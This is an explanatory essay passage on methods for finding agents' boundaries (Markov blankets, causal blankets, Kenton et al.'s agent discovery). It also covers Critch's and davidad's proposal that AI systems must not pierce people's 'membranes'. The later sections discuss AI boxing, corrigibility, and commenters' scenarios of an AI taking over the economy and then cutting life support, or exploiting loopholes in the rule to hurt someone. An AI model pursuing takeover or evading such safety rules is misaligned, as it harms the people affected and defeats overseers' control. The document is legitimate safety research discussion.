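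Zarncke wrote that he knew of no implementation that uses blankets to find agents. But Beck and Ramstead had published theirs, with its code, nine months earlier, and he mentions a paper that describes it, *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*. Friston's 2013 simulation also included a search for a blanket. Perhaps Zarncke meant that the earlier programs look for objects rather than agents, but his own program doesn't test for agency either, because its only criterion is the blanket, which solar panels also meet.

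Zarncke doesn't claim that the method works on real-world data yet. He worries that an unrecorded common cause could lead it to put a boundary in the wrong place, and that it may miss agents built on language models, which can run across several computers and depend on human operators. The Foresight Institute's page *Gunnar Zarncke* describes a 2026 project that would develop the method to help regulators detect agents without relying on what the agents' designers say.

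### If somebody has already drawn the line

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, start with a system that someone has already divided into two parts, X and Y, and calculate what passes between them. They treat two histories of X, x and x̂, as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions for Y:

p(y_{t+1} | x, y) = p(y_{t+1} | x̂, y)

for every history y of Y and every next state y_{t+1}. The active variable records which group of equivalent histories X is in, and the sensory variable does the same for Y's histories and their effect on X.

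For example, let X be a heater with its controls and Y the rest of the room, and suppose the controls check only whether the room is below 18 degrees. Room temperatures of 12 and 15 degrees then lead to the same predictions for the heater, so the sensory variable has only two values. The active variable is whether the heater is on.

Rosas and colleagues prove that every two-part system has exactly one causal blanket, apart from how its values are named. The proof doesn't require a steady state, and the system's parts can have long memories. They object that Friston's blanket, which is defined at a single instant, doesn't allow an agent to keep an old memory that its current senses and actions don't reflect.

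The drawback of this generality is that, by definition, anything that gets in counts as sensed, so no division can leak and a sedative counts as a perception. In the coin machine, the sensory variable is the last toss, whether the toss reaches the memory through the sensor or through the hole beside it.

The method measures how badly a division fits. If one power cut switches off the heater and a radio across the room in the same step, the two sides stay correlated even after accounting for both histories. The remaining correlation, I(X_{t+1}; Y_{t+1} | both histories), is part of integrated information. Rosas and colleagues suggest using it to judge which divisions suit a description in terms of perception and action, though sampling too infrequently can also produce it. They don't test the idea on any data.

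*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* gives a graded score to a line that someone has drawn:

ρ = 1 − I(inside; outside | blanket) / I(inside; outside)

The score is 1 if the blanket accounts for everything the two sides share, and 0 if it accounts for nothing. In the one-way chain of e, b and i, where e can influence i only through b, the score is 0.95 when both links have strength 1 and 0.11 when they have strength 3. To estimate the score at each point in space, Luca Possati draws two circles around the point, with radii of 0.1 and 0.2 in his simulations. He treats the inner disc as the inside, the ring as the blanket and the rest as the outside. The result is a map of how well each place is insulated, but empty air gets a score just as an animal does, and the radii are set by hand.

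### A mouse on ice

None of these methods tests whether a thing acts for a reason. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Testing for this requires experiments, because records show only how a system behaved when its actions had their actual effects.

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. We can change the ice, the cheese or both, and work out the mouse's chance of getting the cheese in each case.

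| Chance of going the intended way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it tries right | Cheese if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the changes will try left in the two middle cases and right in the others. A clockwork mouse that always runs right does equally well in the first case but never changes direction.

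Two more experiments show what the mouse wants. In the first, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by handing it out at random. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. In the second, she makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. A mouse that chooses in order to get the cheese will then stop responding to where the cheese is. If its behaviour still changes with the cheese's location, the change has some other cause and doesn't count as a decision.

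Kenton and colleagues turned this into an algorithm and proved that it correctly identifies decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can set any rule in the system as they like. The basic procedure tests every pair of variables under every setting of the rest. If a system has ten variables, each with its own rule, and every variable and rule has two settings, that could take about 100 million comparisons. Kenton and colleagues note that faster procedures exist.

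This definition has odd consequences for the question of where an agent ends. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a trained AI system whose policy no longer changes usually isn't an agent by this definition, but its training process is. (A system that reads that two buttons have been swapped, and then presses the other one, would presumably qualify by itself.)

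The results also depend on the choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If we leave the cheese out of the model, the mouse appears to want the right-hand square for its own sake. If we leave out the mouse's choice, its position becomes the decision. One common design for AI training has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which rates them. The method finds two agents in a detailed model of this design and one in a coarser model. It also merges a human and a robot that share a goal into one agent.

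The method is still useful for catching mistakes. Other researchers had proposed a content recommender that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, and had concluded from a causal diagram that it had no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues showed that if the user model is built from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. By their definition, this means the recommender would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

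### Objects that aren't agents

Beck and Ramstead, like Zarncke, tested their programs only on simulations. Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper, including those about AI systems. So none of these methods has yet found the boundary of a real organism or AI system.

The 2021 paper on blankets in the brain, by Friston and others, used scans of a human brain, but it divided the brain into regions, so it couldn't show where the person ends. Beck and Ramstead also point out that it looks for a blanket in the brain's long-run statistics, where even systems with real blanket structure seldom have one. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) applies Markov blankets to real monitoring data from IT systems, but it looks for periods in which different causal relationships hold. The boundaries between these periods are in time, so they are closer to the switch between the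 two lobes of the Lorenz attractor than to the edge of a cell. The method had trouble locating the changes from one period to the next, and its experiments used only linear relationships and two or three periods.

The toy systems show that a blanket can follow a thing that moves and replaces its matter, which some critics had doubted. But people chose the number of hidden variables, the number of objects and often the standard of success, so these results don't show that the method finds the right blanket without help.

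Objects and agents are not always the same things. Beck and Ramstead's program classifies a flame as an object, but it is probably not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the rules of burning don't change to suit the consequences. A firm that sets its prices to suit its customers is an agent, though its offices, staff and bank accounts are scattered. The agent that includes a thermostat also includes the engineer who designed it, who may have retired years ago, so no boundary drawn in data recorded in the room would contain the whole agent.

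One could combine the two approaches, using a blanket to find candidates and then changing the effects of each candidate's actions to see whether it adapts. This would need a boundary that separates sensing from acting, which Beck and Ramstead's program doesn't provide. It would also need a system that researchers can safely tamper with, so a simulation would be the natural place to start. Zarncke calls such experiments promising but left them out of his program.

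## A rule for AI: leave agents' membranes intact

Critch wanted a definition of boundaries because he thought it would help explain how separate parties reach agreements, and because he wanted AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole. Other researchers have turned the second idea into a proposed safety rule, and they often call the boundary a membrane.

### What a fence does for a bargain

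Game theorists have trouble predicting how people will behave when they deal with each other repeatedly. Results called folk theorems show that when players meet again and again, or can make commitments to each other, a huge range of outcomes can be stable. Bargaining theory narrows the range. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, picks the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the two players get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if talks fail.

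Suppose Ann and Bob have £100 to divide. If both get nothing when talks fail, they get £50 each. But if Ann can credibly threaten to smash £40 worth of Bob's furniture, his fallback drops to −£40 and the solution gives her £70 and him £30, without her having to carry out the threat. A good lock on Bob's door would restore the even split.

Nash wrote about this problem in 1953, three years after he proposed the solution. Critch suggests that boundaries can set the fallback. Before the talks, one asks whether something physical already separates the parties. If not, one asks whether a social convention protects them, and if there is none, whether they would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew who they would be. The last question matters most to someone with no physical or social protection, and it is also the hardest to answer by measurement.

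Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, thought there might be a hierarchy of bargains. If a bargain would break the parties' boundaries, they could fall back to tighter, less comfortable boundaries and bargain again. Jan Kulveit objected that Friston and the biologists who study how cells produce themselves already understood that living systems need boundaries. Critch agreed but said the idea had not adequately reached economics and game theory.

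### Could strangers agree on it?

Critch conjectures that respect for boundaries tends to emerge among living systems, because an organism can often see where a stranger stops but has to infer the stranger's preferences from behaviour. Critch therefore expects boundaries to work as a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on without discussing it because it stands out.

Critch's evidence from human life is the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, which codifies respect for people's autonomy, meaning their ability to make decisions. Critch regards the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence, so he considers the report a good model of how such an intelligence should treat people. But humans wrote those rules for other humans, so the report is weak evidence of what very different organisms would agree on.

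Predators and parasites are an obvious problem for the conjecture, since they have long lived alongside their victims without learning to respect them. Critch limits the claim to colonies and to interactions in which everyone can gain, which excludes most of these cases. That limit may also exclude an AI that has nothing to gain from people.

The contrast with preferences is also weaker than it looks. One commenter pointed out that preferences are part of the world too, and that a program could display its preferences in its source code. As in the biased coin example, two observers who assign different probabilities to events will also disagree about how many bits cross a boundary.

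### Two paramecia

A rule against crossing boundaries would forbid many things nobody minds. In Critch's example, two paramecia (single-celled organisms) named Alex and Bailey open up to each other to exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule also leads Bailey to open, DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either.

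The coin machine with a shutter shows the difference in bits. Suppose the machine opens its shutter whenever its memory is 1. Anyone who knows the memory can predict the opening, so infiltration is zero at that step. At the next step the coin sets the memory directly, which is 1 bit of infiltration. Now suppose a burglar outside pries the shutter open on a tenth of occasions. The violation causes 0.47 bits of infiltration at the step when the shutter moves, before anything has come through, because only someone who can see the burglar knows that it is about to open. At the open step, 1 bit enters through the shutter as before.

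A burglar can also trick the machine into opening the shutter. In the comments on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), somebody asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary, since viruses generally don't break through the membrane and the cell lets them in. The commenter could see no difference between viruses and nutrients that didn't depend on what the cell prefers.

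Critch's fourth condition suggests a way to distinguish viruses from nutrients without mentioning preferences. A cell that admits a virus is following a rule that will soon stop describing the cell, whereas admitting nutrients helps keep the rule true. But by this test, a smoker violates his own boundary, and so does a soldier who volunteers for a mission she won't survive.

### Old problems in new terms

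In Part 3b, Critch discusses problems that AI safety researchers had already named. One is containment, which means keeping an AI in a "box" from which it can affect the world only through a few outputs. Some people argue that a well-designed AI would stay in the box because we prefer it to. Critch wants to define the box by the flow of information, because he considers this easier to specify than preferences.

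Corrigibility means that an AI cooperates when people try to correct it. Critch describes a corrigible AI as one that opens its own boundary to them instead of defending it too well. The AI also has to respect a boundary around the people. In a passage quoted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch says the AI must not interfere with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that reduces her ability to decide on corrections.

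The problem of side effects is how to stop an AI from doing damage its instructions never mentioned. Critch suggests that doing "enough" usually means enough to keep some living system working, and that doing "too much" often means breaking into another one. His example of a well-behaved agent is an electrician who may affect your home, but only through the repairs you agreed to. An electrician who hacks the thermostat to email your mother has overstepped, even if he touched only electrical equipment.

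The electrician is a good example of what people want from an AI, but the example depends mostly on the agreement about repairs. Counting bits wouldn't distinguish the welcome repair from the unwelcome email unless the count also included what the householder had agreed to.

Critch's readers showed the most interest in preference plasticity, the fact that people's preferences change and that others can change them. We have rules for updating beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem, but nothing comparable for preferences. Critch does not offer such a rule, but he hopes to learn something from embryos, in which cells open junctions to each other and so cooperate to build a body.

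### A safety specification that leaves out most of ethics

The most concrete use of boundaries comes from David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. In his Open Agency Architecture, published in December 2022, people and AI systems build a detailed formal model of the world. A powerful AI, isolated from the outside world, plans limited tasks over limited periods. Nobody carries out a plan until it has been checked against a list of safety conditions, including not violating people's boundaries.

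The plan relies on a guess that davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is a list of features that people can understand, and it is feasible to keep all of them near zero, which would very probably prevent an existential catastrophe. Boundary violations are his main candidates for the list. In January 2023 he described defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite goal, because it is much less ambitious than loading human values into a machine.

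The goal is deliberately narrow. According to an explanation quoted in Lakin's compilation, the system would probably not keep people from dying of cancer, because a cancer grows inside a person's Markov blanket, but it could protect them from violence and pandemics.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad says he ultimately wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding people from cooperation. He agrees with Lakin that clean air and clean water would need separate conditions. According to the dialogue, he has about £50 million from the British government over three years for the architecture as a whole.

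### Two workshops

Lakin, who writes as Chipmonk, began organising people around the idea in 2023. In *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (Chipmonk, 2023), Lakin invited applications from people with experience of active inference, embedded agency or the junctions between cells. The workshop took place in Austin, Texas, on 10–12 February 2024, with support from the Foresight Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and the donor Blake Borgeson. Thirteen people attended, including Critch, davidad, Garrabrant, Demski and Jeff Beck.

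On his page at the funding site Manifund (2023), Lakin proposed that "chefs" who had thought about boundaries would choose research directions, and "cooks" with time to spare would carry them out. He asked for $40,000 to give four cooks a month's pay each to start, and offered to return the money if the workshop produced no interesting projects. The writer Scott Alexander's grants programme gave him that sum.

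The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in April 2024, at davidad's request, though he couldn't attend. Lakin, Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing and the researcher Manuel Baltieri wanted to bring together people who could build mathematical models. After Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the good regulator theorem, which links controlling a system to having a model of it, a small group tried to write down what his words and symbols meant.

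Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a participant's account, describes how hard this was. Each person was silently translating the discussion into a different branch of mathematics, so every conversation was also an argument about what basic words meant. The participant had hoped to argue about "boundary" and "boundary violation", but the group was still arguing about "system" and "dynamics".

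The group proposed a shared vocabulary from category theory, the mathematics of how things connect and combine. An interface is a type of connection a system can have, and an interaction joins several interfaces into one. A system can't be specified without its interface, so boundaries come first in this vocabulary. But the group still had to define some terms, including "part of the system," which Critch's definition depends on most.

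The workshop produced several short write-ups, including one on generalising a law from control theory and one on nondeterminism. They are useful to specialists, but none defines a boundary violation. Miyazono worried that further work on the problems they raised could move away from Critch's four parts. A working group at a Foresight Institute workshop had discussed two approaches: finding boundaries from correlations, and describing them so that people can understand and respect them. It also suggested that machines might learn boundaries from human feedback.

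Since then the work has mostly moved from the safety rule to detection programs such as Beck and Ramstead's and Zarncke's. Lakin's index of his own posts, *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, mostly lists posts from 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, in a comment on a proposal for a "night-watchman" superintelligence, he still referred readers to the dialogue with davidad.

### Stating the rule

In words, the rule is that an AI should not cause infiltration across a person's boundary unless that person's own decision opened it. Replying to a comment on Lakin's post, davidad gave the most exact version of what counts as a violation. Start with a simplified model in which the outside affects the person only through the proper channels. Compare its predictions with those of the best model that has the same variables but allows influences to cross anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes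 the simplified model do worse by this comparison than it would have done without the action:

piercing(a) = Err(r | a) − Err(r | no action)

Here r is the simplified description of the person, and Err is the gap between the two models. If one describes the world in full detail and measures errors as surprise in bits, Err is Critch's description error.

This version detects some interference that infiltration doesn't. When a drug makes the coin machine's memory reverse what the sensor shows, infiltration is zero if the drug's port belongs to the passive boundary. But suppose r assigns 99% probability to the memory matching the sensor. Its error is then about 0.01 bits per step without the drug and 6.6 bits with it. So a sedative in someone's coffee counts as piercing, because r describes how the person normally works and nobody adjusts it to fit the drug.

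The result now depends on a view of what is normal for people and on what "no action" means. It isn't wrong for a passing mule farmer to leave a heart attack untreated, but it is wrong for a doctor on duty. Lakin thinks membranes can supply the default, which is to mind one's own business, and that a limited number of agreements, such as the doctor's contract, can add duties.

### Trying it on people

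Another commenter on Lakin's post asked about seven cases, and davidad gave a ruling on each.

| What somebody does | Does it pierce the boundary? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| distracts a person by talking | probably not | speech uses the ordinary channel of the senses |
| destroys all her food sources | almost surely not | food needs a separate condition |
| withholds a cure while she is dying | no | an omission has no counterfactual effect |
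| seals her house in concrete with her inside | probably | people can normally walk to nearby streets |
| gives her food she would have bought anyway | probably not | she can still refuse it |
| offers a bad trade that an advert has primed her to accept | no | the trader didn't corrupt her judgement |
| shows her the advert | maybe | familiar adverts fit the model of normal life |

An AI that followed only this rule could starve everybody, so davidad adds conditions for food, water and air. The other cases are harder to fix by adding conditions.

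If a patient agrees on Monday to an operation on Tuesday, she is unconscious when the surgeon cuts her. The rule therefore has to count her earlier consent and specify how long it lasts. It also has to cover an accident victim who never made a decision. According to davidad, a "boundary protocol" would have to handle surgery, because otherwise an overzealous protector would stop the surgeon. He thinks Critch's vision of such protocols would be better than his own idea of boundaries, but he doesn't know how to work out the mathematics. Lakin adds that some acts are still violations even with consent.

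Even manipulative speech causes no infiltration, because it enters through the ears. In davidad's version, only unprecedented "superstimuli" would count as infiltration. He calls this a weak point, because existing adverts are bad enough. He suggests forbidding superhuman systems to communicate with people and having human-level AIs reject any planned action that looks like a message. That would stop a manipulative AI, but it would also stop an AI doctor from explaining a diagnosis. A commenter thought such a ban was unrealistic while countries and advertisers use the same techniques against each other.

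One commenter imagined a billion AI systems that each add a little toxic gas to the atmosphere and together make the planet uninhabitable. A rule that tolerates small leaks would allow every one of these systems. If the limit is a thousandth of a bit and each system contributes a billionth, they all comply. But if the effects add up, each person's boundary leaks 1 bit. A stricter limit doesn't work either. Miyazono considered the carbon dioxide in his own breath, a little alcohol in someone's food, and a lot of alcohol, and couldn't find a single test that separated the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones.

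A newborn has skin and a nervous system, so it has a boundary by Critch's measures. But its parents feed it, wash it and have it vaccinated, and it decides none of this. Unless the parents' decisions count as the baby's, the rule forbids ordinary care. Miyazono also asked when a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own, which measuring infiltration can't settle.

Miyazono asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if the boundary depends on staying alive. Critch's fourth condition makes this question awkward, because it describes a living system as one whose decisions keep it going. A patient's decision to die would legitimately open her boundary, but the condition leaves out decisions of that kind.

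Several commenters pointed out that someone can badly hurt a woman without touching her by killing her family. One of them answered that a family, a friendship or a company also has a membrane, which its members defend to different degrees. He wanted to add up all the possible membranes, giving most of the weight to individual people. This protects the family, but it also seems to count against a daughter who leaves home. He acknowledged that a group can dissolve without anything having gone wrong, and that the theory would have to allow for that.

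Suppose someone locks two people in a closet. Their skin is intact, but by analogy with the concrete, the lock probably counts as piercing their membranes. A second lock adds nothing, because they already can't leave. They also can't keep the distance that strangers normally keep, so they have to work out new boundaries, such as who sits where and who stretches out first.

### Which membranes, and who chose them

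The closet example supports a criticism that a reader made of Critch's definition. The reader thinks that boundaries are so useful for coordination that people have come to treat them as ends in themselves. He would ask which boundaries suit our situation and goal, instead of asking, as Critch does, how to coordinate given the boundaries we have.

Both can be right about different boundaries. The two people in the closet must renegotiate their personal space but not their skin, which was there before they met. Critch says explicitly that he doesn't mean just any social norm, but his examples include fences and national borders, which people drew by agreement or by force. For these, Miyazono would let an AI adopt the boundaries that laws and customs already protect, which would make the system easier to deploy. The rule would then depend much more on law and custom than on facts about information.

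Even for skin, someone has to decide whose skin matters. A bacterium has a membrane, and a surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the boundaries of millions of living cells. Lakin accepts that people don't value most of the Markov blankets one could find, and davidad limits the rule mainly to human beings, with some protection for animals and perhaps institutions. This is sensible, but it means that people's values determine which membranes the rule protects, so Critch's hope of treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences is only partly met. An AI would need to be told which beings count, which is still much less information than a full account of what those beings want.

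The rule also requires locating the boundaries, which the detection programs have not yet done for a real organism. The problem is less severe in davidad's plan, because people help build the world model and could label the humans in it. Such labeling might not work for an AI that learns its own world model and keeps changing it.

Some criticism concerns what the rule would permit. A commenter on Lakin's compilation, who thinks boundaries can be formalised, argued that no single rule about them is enough. In the commenter's example, an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then switches off the systems that keep them alive. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft. When the same commenter raised killing Hitler in 1940, Lakin considered minimising the total number of violations, but disliked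 how close this came to utilitarianism.

Another commenter described an AI that wants to hurt a man named Steve. It creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer without ever telling him, so nothing inside his membrane changes. People can patch the rule against this, but a clever AI will find gaps that they can't. The commenter concluded that the intuition behind membranes would be more useful for choosing an AI's goals, by giving each person real influence over any goals that concern them.

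This is probably the most serious difficulty, though it applies to almost any list of prohibitions. It is less damaging to davidad's plan, which keeps the AI in a box and checks its proposals, than to a plan that lets the AI act freely as long as it obeys the rule. But the checks can only look for violations on the list.

In an imaginary conversation that Lakin wrote to summarise Demski's views, and that Demski commented on in draft, Demski says he would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary". This goes further than any of the definitions above, because Critch and davidad measure what an action does to a boundary. A definition of trying would also have to describe the AI's beliefs and choices, including what it expects to happen and what it would do if it found a gap in the rule.
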